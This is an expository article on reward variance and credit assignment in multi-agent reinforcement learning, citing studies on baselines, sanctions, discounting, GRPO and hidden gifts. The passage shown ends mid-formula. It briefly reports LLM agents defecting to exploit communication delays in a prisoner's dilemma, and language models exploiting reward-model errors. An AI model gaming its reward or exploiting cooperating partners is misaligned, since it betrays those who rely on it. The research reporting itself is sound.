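# Reward variance and credit assignment in social environments

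## What reward variance and credit assignment mean among other learners

Reinforcement learning is the branch of machine learning in which a program, the agent, learns from the numerical rewards that follow its actions. Credit assignment means working out which earlier action, the agent's own or somebody else's, produced a later reward. Li, Lee and Bareinboim (2026), in *Counterfactual Shapley Credit Assignment*, trace the problem back to the AI pioneer Marvin Minsky, who in 1961 described it as dividing the credit for a successful strategy among the many decisions behind it. Reward variance measures how widely rewards spread around their average. The agent can learn from some of that spread which of its actions bring higher rewards, but some of it is luck.

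Other agents make rewards more variable and credit harder to assign. An agent that shares food today may get something back next week, or get it from a third party, or get nothing, and dozens of unrelated events affect its rewards in the meantime. Sharing may well increase its rewards on average, but the agent may not be able to learn this from its own experience.

### The learning loop

A single agent learns in a loop. It observes the state of its surroundings, picks an action according to its policy (a rule that gives each available action a probability), receives a reward and enters a new state. After some number of rounds, a learning algorithm adjusts the policy. With several learners, the loop becomes a Markov game. *SocialJax* (Guo, Shi and colleagues, 2025) uses the standard definition for a suite of small grid worlds, in which the next state and every agent's reward depend on all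 the agents' actions, and each agent observes only part of the state. The same action in the same spot can bring a different reward because a co-player (another agent in the same environment, often also learning) acted differently.

The agent tries to increase its return, the sum of the rewards that come after an action. Later rewards usually count for less. In the notation of Mishra, Chakraborty and Kapusuzoglu (2026), in *On the Policy Gradient Foundations of Group Relative Policy Optimization*, the return from step t is

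Gₜ = rₜ₊₁ + γ rₜ₊₂ + γ² rₜ₊₃ + …

where r is the reward and the discount factor γ lies between 0 and 1. At γ = 0.99, a delay of 100 steps leaves a reward with about 37% of its face value.

A policy gradient method makes actions more likely in proportion to the return that followed them. It moves the policy's parameters θ in the direction

∇J(θ) = E[ Σₜ γᵗ Gₜ ∇ log π(aₜ | sₜ) ]

Here J is the expected return, π(a | s) is the policy's probability of taking action a in state s, and ∇ log π is the change in the parameters that would make the action more likely. We can't compute this expectation exactly except in small environments, so REINFORCE, the classic algorithm of this kind, estimates it using the return that followed each action. The estimate is correct on average but very noisy.

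The usual remedy is a baseline, a reference value b that the algorithm subtracts from the return. An action then becomes more likely only if it did better than expected. Putting Gₜ − b(sₜ) in place of Gₜ leaves the average direction alone, because probabilities always sum to 1:

E[ b(s) ∇ log π(a | s) ] = b(s) ∇ Σₐ π(a | s) = b(s) ∇ 1 = 0

Most algorithms take b to be an estimate of the average return from that state.

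Such a baseline cannot correct for anything the agent learns only afterwards, which often includes how co-players behave. *Counterfactual Credit Assignment in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning* (Mesnard, Weber and colleagues, 2020) gives the example of Alice, who joins a football game with strangers. She plays badly, but her teammate Megan turns out to be excellent and scores the winning goal. A win counts +1 and a loss −1. Alice could not have known how good Megan was, so she expected an even chance of winning, which made her baseline 0. The full +1 therefore reinforces every mistake she made. If she could include Megan's skill in the baseline after the game, the baseline would be close to 1 and her mistakes would get almost no reinforcement.

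### Social dilemmas, norms and sanctions

Alice and Megan want the same result. In a social dilemma, by contrast, each agent gains by defecting, but all do better if all cooperate. Guo and colleagues define this using two functions, R_c(k) for the average payoff to a cooperator and R_d(k) for the average payoff to a defector when k of the N agents cooperate. Universal cooperation must give a higher payoff than universal defection, R_c(N) > R_d(0), and than cooperating while the others defect. There must also be at least one of two temptations to defect. Under "fear", defecting gives a higher payoff than cooperating when few agents cooperate, and under "greed", it does so when many cooperate. This definition is slightly looser than the everyday one, since defecting need not give a higher payoff at every level of cooperation.

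In the grid world Clean Up, players earn reward by eating apples, which grow only while a nearby river stays clean. A player that leaves to clean the river gives up apples, but everyone benefits from its work. In Commons Harvest, the chance that apples grow back depends on how many are left nearby, and a patch never grows back once its last apple is gone.

Human groups often get out of such traps through norms. A norm is a shared classification of behaviour as approved or disapproved, backed by the responses of others. A sanction is a penalty that one agent imposes on another for disapproved behaviour. Vinitsky, Köster and colleagues illustrate the idea with car horns in *A learning agent that acquires social norms from public sanctions* (2021). A driver can sanction whenever another car is within earshot. Honking counts as disapproval and keeping quiet counts as approval, which works because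 all drivers know what an angry honk means.

In this account, sanctions can change the payoffs. If cheating yields 2 more than honesty but a cheat can expect a sanction worth 3, honesty has the higher expected payoff. Sanctions can also help a group settle on one of several workable arrangements, such as which side of the road to drive on. They don't guarantee a good outcome, since a group can punish people just as firmly for breaking a pointless or harmful rule.

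Leibo, Vezhnevets and colleagues (2026), in *A Theory of Appropriateness That Accounts for Norms of Rationality*, reject the payoff reading as a theory of people. They agree that sanctions, including smiles, frowns and gossip, maintain norms. But they model a person as completing a familiar pattern by asking what a person like this does in a situation like this, which doesn't require a built-in reward. They object that the modeller has to pick the numbers in a payoff model, and that small changes in how those numbers are ordered can change the result dramatically. The objection is reasonable for models of people. But an agent that learns by policy gradient does have a numerical reward, and a sanction trains it only through the return.

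### Noise variance and signal variance

Suppose that an agent in some state chooses an action a and then collects a return R. The law of total variance splits the spread of R in two:

Var(R) = E[ Var(R | a) ] + Var( E[R | a] )

The noise variance, E[ Var(R | a) ], is how much the return varies when the agent's action is held fixed, averaged over actions. The signal variance, Var( E[R | a] ), is how much the average return differs between actions, and if it is zero, there is nothing to learn. When other agents are present, some of the noise variance comes from variation in their actions. This cross-agent noise tends to grow with the number of other agents.

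If an agent chooses between two actions whose average returns differ by Δ, and takes one of them with probability p, the signal variance is p(1 − p)Δ². This variance is small when the average returns are nearly equal or when the agent rarely takes one of the actions.

Tucker, Bhupatiraju and colleagues (2018), in *The Mirage of Action-Dependent Baselines in Reinforcement Learning*, apply the same law to the policy gradient. They split its variance into terms for the choice of action, everything that happens after the action, and the limited number of states that the agent visits. The baseline appears only in the term for the choice of action. When they measured the terms on a simulated humanoid robot, using plain discounted returns, the variance from events after the action was much larger than the variance from the choice of action that remained with an ordinary baseline. Even a perfect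 baseline would therefore have reduced the total variance only a little further. In a social environment, co-players respond after the action, so a baseline does not reduce the variance that comes from their responses.

### How many trials it takes to learn that helping pays

Let helping cost 1, and suppose that the recipient repays 3 half the time and nothing otherwise. Helping then gains 3 × 0.5 − 1 = 0.5 on average, so the incentive to help is real. Now let the agent's return have a total standard deviation σ of 10 whichever way it acts, because of everything else that goes on around it. After n trials of each action, the difference between the two average returns has a standard error of √(2σ²/n). Setting the true difference Δ equal to two standard errors gives

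n = 8σ²/Δ² = 8 × 100 / 0.25 = 3,200

trials of helping and as many of not helping. Even then the measured difference has the wrong sign about 2% of the time.

| Change to the environment | Average gain from helping | Trials needed of each action |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.5 | 3,200 |
| Standard deviation falls from 10 to 5 | 0.5 | 800 |
| A sure repayment of 1.5 replaces the lottery | 0.5 | about 3,160 |
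| A sure repayment of 3 replaces the lottery | 2 | about 200 |

Replacing the repayment lottery with a sure repayment of 1.5 hardly makes cooperation easier to learn, because the lottery contributes only 2.25 of the total variance of 100. Anyone who wants to make cooperation easier to learn by reducing noise first needs to find out where the noise comes from.

A guaranteed repayment of 3 raises the gain from helping from 0.5 to 2. This cuts the number of trials needed by a factor of sixteen, since n is inversely proportional to the square of Δ. But it also changes the incentive, so an agent that learns to help under these terms hasn't shown that it could have detected the original gain of 0.5.

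These figures assume that the agent tries both actions equally often. If it helps with probability p, the two-standard-error rule requires 4σ²/(p(1 − p)Δ²) trials in total, which is four times the noise variance divided by the signal variance. That is 6,400 trials at p = 0.5, as before, but nearly 34,000 at p = 0.05. An agent that now rarely helps, perhaps after a run of bad luck, therefore gathers evidence about helping more slowly.

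Reducing noise also doesn't solve a social dilemma. If nobody ever repays help, helping loses 1 on average, and with less noise the agent just learns sooner that it should stop helping.

### Too little reward variance

So far variance has been a problem, but Razin, Wang and colleagues (2025) show in *What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?* that too little of it also harms learning. They study reinforcement learning from human feedback, in which a reward model fitted to human preferences scores a language model's outputs, and a policy gradient method raises the expected score. They define reward variance as the variance of those scores across the outputs the language model is likely to produce, and they warn against confusing it with the variance of gradient estimates. Such a reward model gives the same output the same score every time, so in the identity above, the noise variance is zero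 and all of the reward variance is signal variance.

Under the main theorem, the time needed to raise the expected reward by a given amount grows at least in proportion to V^(−1/3), where V is the average reward variance at the start of training. If V is 1,000 times smaller, this lower bound is ten times larger. With a softmax policy (the usual way of turning a network's outputs into probabilities), the gradient and the higher derivatives both shrink with the reward variance, so the gradient cannot recover quickly. When the variance is low, the objective is therefore flat around the starting point, however accurate the reward model is.

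A more accurate reward model can therefore be worse for training. Common benchmarks measure accuracy as the share of output pairs that the reward model ranks correctly, regardless of how far apart their scores are. A reward model can rank every output correctly and still give all the likely ones nearly the same score. Razin and colleagues prove that training with such a model can take arbitrarily long. Training can be faster with a model that ranks nearly every pair wrongly but gives one good output a much higher score than the rest.

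An experiment tested this on Pythia-2.8B, a language model with 2.8 billion parameters, with another reward model standing in for the true reward. A perfectly accurate reward model with compressed gaps between its scores had a reward variance of 0.111. One that ranked only 66% of pairs of the language model's own outputs correctly had a variance of 0.630, and the true reward rose significantly faster under less accurate models like it. Across the reward models tested, reward variance correlated at 0.83 with the gain in true reward after one pass through the data, while accuracy on the language model's own outputs correlated at −0.28. The experiment used only a handful of reward models, so the exact figures don't deserve much weight. The advantage also doesn't last if training runs long enough, because the true reward under an imperfect reward model levels off sooner and may fall as the language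 model starts to exploit errors in the scores.

The flatness result applies to any environment in which the agent has a softmax policy, including social ones. The comparison between accurate and inaccurate models assumes a simpler policy, with a separate parameter for each output. A community that rates helpers 5.01 and cheats 5.00 ranks them correctly but gives a learner almost nothing to learn from. Multiplying every rating by ten helps little. The variance of the signal rises a hundredfold, but the errors in a gradient estimated from samples grow along with the signal, and rescaling did not change the pattern in preliminary experiments by Razin and colleagues.

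The extreme case, in which rewards don't vary at all, occurs in group-based training of language models. In Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), a widely used algorithm, the model answers the same prompt several times, and the credit for each answer is its reward minus the group's average, divided by the group's standard deviation. If all the rewards are equal, every answer gets zero credit and the model learns nothing from those rewards. *ExTra* (2026) proves that the reward-driven gradient is then zero whatever the parameters, so only the penalty for straying from a reference model, if there is one, still has any effect. If the model solves a prompt with probability p, all G answers in a group get the same reward with probability p^G + (1 − p)^G. For eight answers, this is less than 1% at p = 0.5 and 43% at p = 0.1. Koyluoglu (2026), in *Thompson-Sampled Curriculum for GRPO*, found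 that a small language model's eight answers were either all right or all wrong on 51.4% of 37,970 mathematics problems.

Unequal rewards are necessary but not enough. Because GRPO divides by the group's standard deviation, a group whose rewards differ only by luck can produce credits as large as those in a group whose rewards differ by merit, and the errors cancel only over many groups. GRPO also compares only whole answers. Mishra and colleagues prove that when the only reward comes at the end, every token (a word or piece of a word) in an answer gets the same credit, whether it belongs to the decisive step or to filler.

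### Agent design and environment design

Researchers can intervene through agent design, which changes the learner's algorithm, architecture or internal rewards, or through environment design, which changes the payoffs, observations, institutions, co-players or order of tasks.

Li and colleagues improved learning by changing the agent's algorithm and leaving the game's payoffs alone. In their SkillLuck test, an agent makes 100 moves, the first of which picks a branch. On the skill branch, the last move decides whether the agent earns 1 or nothing, and on the luck branch a coin toss decides. Several existing algorithms learn to pick the skill branch when the rewards contain no added noise. When the researchers added noise with a standard deviation of 3 to every reward, REINFORCE and PPO, a popular policy gradient method, both failed. The new algorithm did better than all the others tested.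 It compares each run with a simulated run that has the same noise but some different actions, so the shared noise cancels.

The planning agent in *Adaptive Mechanism Design* (2018) changes the learners' incentives rather than their algorithm. It gets them to cooperate in simple two-player dilemmas where they would otherwise learn to defect. In some of the games, cooperation lasted after the experimenters switched the planner off, while in others the planner had to keep intervening, but less and less often.

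Environment design can also work without changing the payoffs. Koyluoglu keeps the rewards and the update rule fixed and chooses which problems the model sees next, favouring the kinds that have recently produced a spread of rewards. This removed between 55% and 96% of the groups in which all rewards were equal. It doesn't help with problems the model never solves, because no choice of problems can create a gradient there.

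Whether a change counts as agent design or environment design depends on whose learning is in question. In *A Principle of Targeted Intervention for Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2025), the designer intervenes on a single agent. The other agents keep their own algorithms, but their environment changes because one of their neighbours now behaves differently. Vinitsky and colleagues combine both kinds of design. They let every agent see all the sanctions in the game, which is environment design, and they build in a motivation to punish what the group punishes, which is agent design.

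A designer of environments can change an action's mean effect on the return, the noise around that effect, the delay before it occurs, and what the agents observe. Changing one of these sometimes changes another. A fine of 10 imposed on one offence in ten has the same mean effect as a fine of 1 imposed on every offence, but the rare fine adds a variance of 9, while the certain fine adds none.

Delay is hard to classify because, under discounting, it changes the incentive as well as the signal. At γ = 0.99, an average repayment of 1.5 that arrives more than 40 steps later is worth less than the 1 unit of reward the helper gives up. Moving the repayment from step 100 to step 10 therefore gives the agent an incentive to help, because helping now raises its discounted return instead of lowering it.

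More trials may not make up for a lack of observation. Zhang (2026), in *From Reasoning to Agentic*, proves this with a toy case in which a hidden coin determines which of two actions the agent takes, and the recorded reward is always 1. The record is equally consistent with the second action raising the expected reward by a half compared with the first and with it lowering the reward by a half, so no amount of such data can show even whether the second action helps or harms. The proof depends on the coin determining the action, however. An agent that sometimes chooses its action by its own random draw can tell the two possibilities apart if it sees the rewards that follow.

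## Consequences that arrive late or are never observed

The consequences of social behaviour often come long after the behaviour. A cheat gains at once and loses only when the victim retaliates, or when word reaches somebody whose help the cheat needs later. Damage to a shared resource can take even longer to appear. *Inequity aversion improves cooperation in intertemporal social dilemmas* (Hughes, Leibo and colleagues, 2018) uses a version of Commons Harvest in which a bare spot grows a new apple with a probability of 2% per step when two apples remain nearby, and 0.5% when only one does. Eating one of the two therefore raises the average wait for a new apple there from 50 steps to 200. The agent that eats it gets the full reward immediately, while the loss falls on whoever looks for apples there later.

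Many acts draw no response. Balafoutas, Nikiforakis and Rockenbach (2016), in *Altruistic punishment does not increase with the severity of norm violations*, had actors drop litter in front of a lone passenger 404 times at two railway stations in Cologne. Passengers reprimanded the actor in about 15% of cases. They did so no more often for a large paper bag of rubbish than for a coffee cup, although people surveyed at the stations judged the bag to be worse. If each offence has an independent 15% chance of drawing a reprimand, someone who litters ten times has about a one in five chance of never receiving one.

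Other responses happen out of sight. In half of the trials, the actor then dropped some books, and only about 12% of passengers helped to pick them up, compared with 42.9% in an earlier experiment at the same place where the actor hadn't littered. Passengers were punishing the actor by withholding help, and those who could do this reprimanded the actor about half as often as those who couldn't (9% against 20%). The silent punishment is harder to learn from because most strangers don't help with dropped books anyway. Someone who has just littered is only about 1.5 times as likely to get no help as someone who hasn't.

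### Delay adds noise and changes the objective

Delay harms learning in two ways, the first of which is by adding noise. In the helping example from the previous section, the agent gives up 1 unit of reward to help and gets back 1.5 on average. Suppose the 1.5 arrives 100 steps later, and each step in between brings an unrelated reward with a standard deviation of 1. If these rewards are independent, their sum has a variance of 100 and a standard deviation of 10. Without discounting, the agent then needs 3,200 trials of each action, as before. The number of trials is proportional to the number of noisy steps, so a delay of 10 steps would require only 320.

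With discounting, the delay also changes the objective. At γ = 0.99, the repayment is worth only 0.55, less than the 1 the agent gives up by helping, so the agent correctly learns not to help, however much data it has.

Discounting does reduce the noise. Li (2026), in *The Variance of Thought*, gives a rule for how variance builds up over a run:

Vₜ = E[Cₜ] + γ² Vₜ₊₁

Here Vₜ is the average variance of the return from step t, and Cₜ is the variance that the agent's choice or the environment adds at step t. Discounting multiplies the variance of noise that enters k steps later by γ²ᵏ, so at γ = 0.99 the variance from the 100 steps falls from 100 to about 44. The table shows how the helping example changes with γ.

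| Discount factor γ | Average gain from helping | Standard deviation of the noise | Trials needed of each action |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | +0.50 | 10.0 | 3,200 |
| 0.999 | +0.36 | 9.5 | about 5,700 |
| 0.996 | +0.005 | 8.3 | about 25 million |
| 0.99 | −0.45 | 6.6 | about 1,700 |

In the last row, 1,700 trials are enough for the agent to learn that helping isn't worthwhile. The break-even point lies just below 0.996. Near that point, the agent may have an incentive to help, but one far too small for it to detect.

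Whether the agent at 0.99 has made a mistake depends on why it discounts. If future rewards are worth less to it, say because the interaction may end at any moment, it is right not to help. But designers often discount for convenience. *Optimizing Agent Behavior over Long Time Scales by Transporting Value* (Hung, Lillicrap and colleagues, 2018) describes discounting as a way to reduce variance that introduces bias. A designer who trains an agent with γ = 0.99 and then judges it by its undiscounted total reward has biased it against any kindness that others return late.

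Their Key-to-Door experiments isolate the effect of noise. A single agent can pick up a key in the first room, collects apples in the second, and needs the key to open a door to a reward in the third. Without discounting, an agent with an ordinary recurrent memory learned to fetch the key when the apple rewards varied little. Its performance fell steadily as the researchers made those rewards more variable, although the key's value did not change.

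Another of their games shows both effects. The agent has to find a coloured square, collect apples for 30 seconds (450 steps), and then pick the same colour from a line-up. With a discount factor of γ = 0.96, a reward 450 steps away keeps about one hundred-millionth of its value, and agents did only slightly better than chance. At γ = 0.998, it keeps about 41%. When the apples were worth nothing, agents with discount factors close enough to 1 solved the game. When each apple was worth 1, agents with γ = 0.998 learned slowly. When each was worth 5, the variance of the apple rewards reached 630, and every agent with a standard learning algorithm failed.

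Hung and colleagues solved both games by changing the agent. In their algorithm, Temporal Value Transport, when an agent strongly recalls an earlier moment, it adds the value it now expects to the reward it recorded for that moment, bypassing the apples in between. In the first room of Key-to-Door, this reduced the variance of the return the agent learned from by a factor of nearly 100. The method depends on a memory of the earlier event, so it can't help an agent assign credit to something it never observed.

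### How much the future has to count

Delayed consequences can support cooperation only if agents give them enough weight. In *Learning to cooperate in a changing world*, Geng, Chen and colleagues (2026) calculated how much weight is enough. They mostly use the donation game, in which an agent that cooperates gives up c and its co-player receives a larger benefit b. They prove that a set of policies is stable under two common types of reinforcement learning if every action it prescribes has a strictly higher expected discounted return than the alternatives.

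Suppose two agents meet repeatedly and both play Win-Stay, Lose-Shift, which means cooperating if both did the same thing last time and defecting otherwise. An agent that cheats once saves c. In the next round both defect, so it misses out on b − c, and after that they cooperate again. Cheating therefore lowers the agent's discounted return if γ(b − c) > c. With b = 5 and c = 1, this requires γ > 0.25. At γ = 0.2, cheating increases the return, so an agent that defects hasn't failed to learn.

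Reputation works in a similar way among strangers. Suppose an agent's next partner sees its reputation with probability q, otherwise assumes it is in good standing, and refuses to help if it sees a bad record. Refusing to help a partner in good standing saves c now and forfeits b later with probability q, so cooperation is stable if γq > c/b, where γ is the discount factor. The effects of delay and missing information therefore multiply. With the same payoffs (b = 5c) and q = 0.9, γ only has to exceed 0.22. If partners see at most one record in five, no discount factor below 1 is high enough.

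Geng and colleagues find the same kind of condition for a shared environment that any defection degrades and mutual cooperation restores. If the benefit of cooperation is b_A in the good state and b_B in the degraded one, unconditional cooperation is stable when γ(b_A − b_B) > c. Cooperation can survive even if the agents know nothing about each other's past behaviour, because their actions affect later payoffs through the state of the environment.

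In all these models, the loss comes in the next round. If the agent instead lost help 100 rounds after earning a bad reputation, γ¹⁰⁰ would replace γ, and the threshold for γ would rise from 0.2 to 0.984 even if everyone saw every record. A higher γ isn't always enough to sustain cooperation. Grim Trigger, which defects forever after one defection, becomes unstable when γ is high and agents rarely try random actions. Tit-for-tat, which copies the co-player's last move, isn't stable at any γ, because a learner facing it does better by always cooperating or always defecting.

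These thresholds show when learners will keep cooperating, not how long they take to start. In simulations by Geng and colleagues that began with defection, learners moved to cooperation through repeated meetings, reputations and a shared environment. But γ was 0.999, far above the thresholds, and the payoffs contained none of the unrelated noise that makes helping hard to evaluate.

Learning on small batches of experience did add noise, and this noise was useful. In a Stag Hunt, a game where mutual cooperation and mutual defection are both stable, learners that started out defecting switched to cooperation sooner when the batches were smaller, because random errors in their estimates moved them out of the worse equilibrium. With this game's payoffs, the errors move learners towards cooperation more often than away from it, but other payoffs would reverse this.

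Experiments with language models give some evidence about the incentive alone, because the models reason about the game instead of learning slowly from noisy rewards. *Talk, Judge, Cooperate* (2026) tested language-model agents in a donation game with discount factors of 0.1, 0.5 and 0.99. Most models, especially those built for reasoning, cooperated more when the discount factor was higher.

Delay can also lead such agents to cheat. In *Cooperation Breakdown in LLM Agents Under Communication Delays*, Nishimoto, Asatani and Sakata (2026) had pairs of agents play a 60-second prisoner's dilemma in which they could change their move every second. An agent that defects against a cooperator earns 5 points per second instead of 3 until the other's retaliation takes effect, so a 5-second delay gains it about 10 points. The prompt stated the delay but didn't suggest exploiting it. Mutual cooperation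 was highest with no delay, fell sharply at 5 and 10 seconds, and partly recovered at 15 and 20. One agent interpreted the lack of retaliation as patience on the other's part, and defected.

Nishimoto and colleagues attribute the recovery to slower cycles of exploitation and revenge. A long delay makes defecting more tempting, but fewer of these cycles start. A simple model of agents that mostly play tit-for-tat, and otherwise defect more often as the delay grows, reproduced the pattern. But a 60-second game leaves little time for revenge when every move takes 20 seconds to arrive, so the recovery might not appear in longer games. The experiment used only ten trials per delay, and all the agents had the same forgiving personality.

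### Inequity aversion as an early warning

One way to deal with a distant loss is to give the agent a reason to care about something that happens sooner. Hughes and colleagues tried this in Clean Up and Commons Harvest with inequity aversion, a dislike of unequal rewards that behavioural economists had used to explain human fairness. Agent i, one of N, learns from the following quantity instead of from its own reward rᵢ:

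uᵢ = rᵢ − α/(N−1) Σⱼ max(eⱼ − eᵢ, 0) − β/(N−1) Σⱼ max(eᵢ − eⱼ, 0)

Each e is a running total of an agent's rewards in which older rewards gradually fade. The α term penalises an agent for falling behind the others, and the β term for getting ahead of them. Hughes and colleagues compare these penalties to envy and guilt. They got their best results with α = 5 and β = 0.05. With those values, in a group of five, an agent that is 10 points ahead of everyone else loses 0.5, while an agent that is 10 points behind just one other loses 12.5.

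Inequality appears as soon as somebody overharvests or leaves the cleaning to others, well before the apples run out, so Hughes and colleagues call inequity aversion an "early warning system". Guilt helped in Clean Up. In groups of five guilty agents, two came to clean the river regularly. Envy didn't help there, but it did in Commons Harvest, because envious agents fined the overharvesters. Each fine reduced the sender's reward by 1 and the target's by 50. A single envious agent among five was enough to make the harvest sustainable, but the group lost a great deal of reward to fines.

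Hughes and colleagues also tested whether timing mattered by delivering the internal penalties late. The benefit disappeared in both games, which is good evidence that inequity aversion had worked by shortening the delay between behaviour and its consequences.

Inequity aversion is mainly a change to the agents' design, although agents must also be able to see one another's recent rewards. It adds a new incentive, so an agent that cooperates under it hasn't necessarily learned anything about the distant loss. It can also let selfish agents exploit guilty ones, which is why guilt produced cooperation only when most of the group had it. In the poisonous-berry experiment, described in a later section, the early warning comes from other agents' behaviour instead.

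### Help that the recipient never sees

People sometimes receive help without ever finding out that anyone helped. A neighbour who leaves a parking space free does the next driver a favour, but the driver sees only an empty space. Malenfant and Richards (2026) call such acts hidden gifts in *The challenge of hidden gifts in multi-agent reinforcement learning*. To study them, they built a small game called the Manitokan task, named after effigies where Indigenous peoples of the North American plains left goods for other travellers.

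Two agents move around a four-by-four grid with one key and two locked doors, one for each agent. An agent that opens its own door earns 0.5. If both doors are open within 150 steps, each agent earns a further 1 and the episode ends. For both to earn this, the first agent to use the key has to drop it so that the other can pick it up. Each agent sees only the nine squares around its own position, and nothing about the key shows whether anyone has used it. The grid is so small that an agent might sometimes see the other one nearby with the key, so the gift may not always be hidden.

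Once an agent has opened its door, it has no further use for the key and loses nothing by giving it up, so the task isn't a social dilemma. If agents don't learn to share the key, it can't be because sharing is against their interests.

Malenfant and Richards tested nine algorithms, all with recurrent memory. VDN, QMIX and QTRAN combine the agents' separate value estimates into one for the team. COMA compares each action with what the agent might have done instead. MAPPO and IPPO are multi-agent versions of PPO, but only MAPPO uses a shared value estimate. MAVEN adds more systematic exploration, and SAF lets agents communicate through a learned channel. The ninth was a plain policy gradient method applied to each agent separately. They trained each algorithm ten times, using 32 copies of the game per run and 10,000 episodes per copy.

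Agents trained with any of the nine methods opened both doors less often than agents that acted at random. According to the 2025 preprint of the same work, agents following the best policy would drop the key a total of once per episode. Agents trained with VDN, QMIX, QTRAN and MAVEN stopped dropping it. MAPPO, IPPO and SAF agents learned to open their own doors, so they earned more reward than random agents, but they rarely shared the key successfully.

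Malenfant and Richards suspect that agents became confused because they lose their own reward if they drop the key too early. An agent that drops the key at random often does so before reaching its door. It may therefore learn that dropping the key is bad, and stop dropping it before learning that dropping it later is good.

The late reward also arrives only if the other agent then finds the key, carries it to its door and opens the door. Li's analysis shows that learning from such a chain takes many runs. Suppose that an agent makes the right choice half the time, and that the reward also requires five later choices, each of which goes right with probability one half. The agent then needs to average about 125 runs in which it chose correctly before the estimated advantage of that choice is as large as the noise in the estimate. With ten later choices, it needs about 4,100. In the Manitokan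 task, the chain gets longer with every extra agent that needs the key.

### What helped in the Manitokan task

Malenfant and Richards first tried to fix the problem by telling each agent whether its door was open and whether it was holding the key. Even with this information, COMA, MAPPO, QMIX and the plain policy gradient method all did worse than random.

Next they told each agent what its own last action had been. The plain policy gradient agents now shared the key far more often than random agents did, while COMA, MAPPO and QMIX still failed. This extra input, combined with the agent's memory, let it connect the collective reward with having dropped the key earlier. The order of events mattered too: when agents received their last eight actions in the correct order, they did about as well as with one, but when the order was scrambled their success fell almost to zero. (The preprint describes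 the successful method as REINFORCE. The published version describes it as actor-critic, which also learns a value estimate.)

Even then, success varied widely. It also depended on a fixed order of play, and choosing at random who moved first in each episode almost eliminated it. Malenfant and Richards blame part of the instability on the collective reward, which depends on a co-player whose policy keeps changing. They therefore split an agent's objective into an individual part and a collective part, J_c, and added a term to the policy gradient. For agent j, whose co-player is agent i, the corrected gradient is

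∇ⱼJ = E[ Q ∇ⱼ log πⱼ + Ψ ∇ⱼ∇ᵢ J_c ]

The first term is the ordinary policy gradient, with Q as the expected return after the action. In the second term, ∇ⱼ∇ᵢ J_c measures how a change in one agent's policy alters the effect of the other's policy on the collective reward. The scaling factor Ψ is one over an expected log-probability. A simpler version, self-correction, uses only the agent's own policy, so it needs no access to the co-player. But the agent must be able to tell collective rewards from individual ones.

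After 26,000 episodes, the plain and corrected agents had all reached fairly high success rates, but success varied somewhat less with the correction term and least with self-correction. Rewarding agents for keeping their behaviour random, a common way to stabilise learning, made little difference. Two versions of LOLA, an earlier method in which an agent anticipates how its co-player will learn, reached similar success rates but were less stable than self-correction.

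Unlike a baseline, the self-correction term changes the average direction of learning. Reversing its sign made agents compete for the key and stop dropping it. The drop in variance was in the agents' success, which is different from the variance of the gradient estimate. The derivation assumes that the agents have already opened both doors, so the experiments support the method more strongly than the mathematics does.

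Malenfant and Richards also tried changing the payoffs for agents that knew their last action. An extra reward for dropping the key after opening the door made success rise faster. A penalty for keeping the key after opening the door backfired, as agents seemed to avoid the key altogether.

| Change | What it alters | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Show whether the door is open and the key is held | Observation | All four algorithms tested stayed below random |
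| Show the agent its last action | Observation | Only plain policy gradient agents succeeded |
| Add the correction or self-correction term | Learner | Steadier success, given the last action |
| Use LOLA | Learner | Similar success, but less steady than self-correction |
| Reward dropping the key after use | Payoffs | Success rose faster |
| Penalise holding the key after use | Payoffs | Agents seemed to avoid the key |

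Showing an agent its last action changes its observation but tells it nothing new about the world. The agent chose that action itself, and a designer could have stored it in the learner's memory instead. None of the added inputs told the recipient that the other agent had dropped the key, and the successful agents learned to give without learning who had helped them. This was possible because the collective reward eventually reached the giver too, which needn't happen outside the game.

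### Hoarding when sharing might not pay

A related environment makes it less clear that sharing is in the agent's interest. *Emergent Reciprocity Through Temporal Credit Assignment in Reinforcement Learning Agents* (Nguyen, Malenfant and Richards, 2025) uses a grid divided into four quadrants, each with its own type of berry. Trees in the centre mark a place where agents can leave berries for one another. Each agent gets its reward only at the end of the episode. The reward rises exponentially with the number of berry types the agent has collected, and every step carries a small penalty.

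A second berry of the same type adds nothing to an agent's reward, so agents could gain by leaving their spares in the centre and picking up what others had left. Four agents trained with a version of PPO for 7,000 episodes on a 30-by-30 grid didn't learn to do this. They dropped berries fairly often early in training but almost never by the end. They mostly stayed in their own quadrants, even though their value estimates became steadily more accurate.

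Nguyen and colleagues see this as a failure of credit assignment over time. The late reward does make any benefit of sharing hard to detect, but sharing may not have benefited a single agent at all. Carrying a spare berry to the centre takes extra steps, each of which is penalised, and brings nothing back unless other agents leave something useful there. If the others hoard, hoarding may be the best response. The researchers could have tested this by making one agent share while the others followed their learned policies, and checking whether its return rose or fell. If it fell, better credit assignment would only have taught the agents to hoard sooner.

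## Noise from the actions of other agents

Even when a reward is immediate and fully observed, an agent may not be able to tell whether its own action or a co-player's produced it. In *Multi-Agent Actor-Critic for Mixed Cooperative-Competitive Environments*, Lowe, Wu and colleagues (2017) trained a speaker and a listener to work together. The speaker knows which of three coloured landmarks is the target but can only send signals. The listener can move but doesn't know the target, and the reward depends on how close it gets to that landmark. If the speaker sends the right signal while the listener is still trying out moves at random, the speaker can receive a low reward for a correct choice.

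After 25,000 episodes, listeners trained with REINFORCE reached the target 13.6% of the time, and those trained with four other standard algorithms reached it between 17% and 32% of the time. These listeners typically learned to ignore the speaker and wait in the middle of the landmarks. Listeners trained with an algorithm that Lowe and colleagues designed for this problem reached the target 84% of the time. The algorithm trains each agent using a critic, a network that predicts the return, and during training the critic receives every agent's actions as input.

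A simpler game shows how this noise grows with the size of the group. N agents share a reward equal to the number of them who clean a river. Each independently cleans half the time, and their choices are the only source of randomness. An agent raises the reward by 1 when it cleans, while each other agent's choice adds 1/4 to the reward's variance. By the two-standard-error rule used earlier, the agent needs 2(N − 1) trials of each action to detect its own effect, which is 20 trials in a group of 11 and 2,000 in a group of 1,001.

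### A bound that grows with the number of agents

Kuba, Wen and colleagues (2021), in *Settling the Variance of Multi-Agent Policy Gradients*, prove a general result of this kind. They compare two estimates of an agent's policy gradient. The decentralised estimate uses the average return after the agent's own action, with everyone else's actions averaged out. The centralised estimate uses the expected return for the exact combination of actions that all the agents took. Both are correct on average, but the centralised one has a higher variance. For agent i in a group of n, the excess is at most

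Bᵢ²/(1 − γ²) × Σⱼ≠ᵢ εⱼ² ≤ (n − 1)(εBᵢ)²/(1 − γ²)

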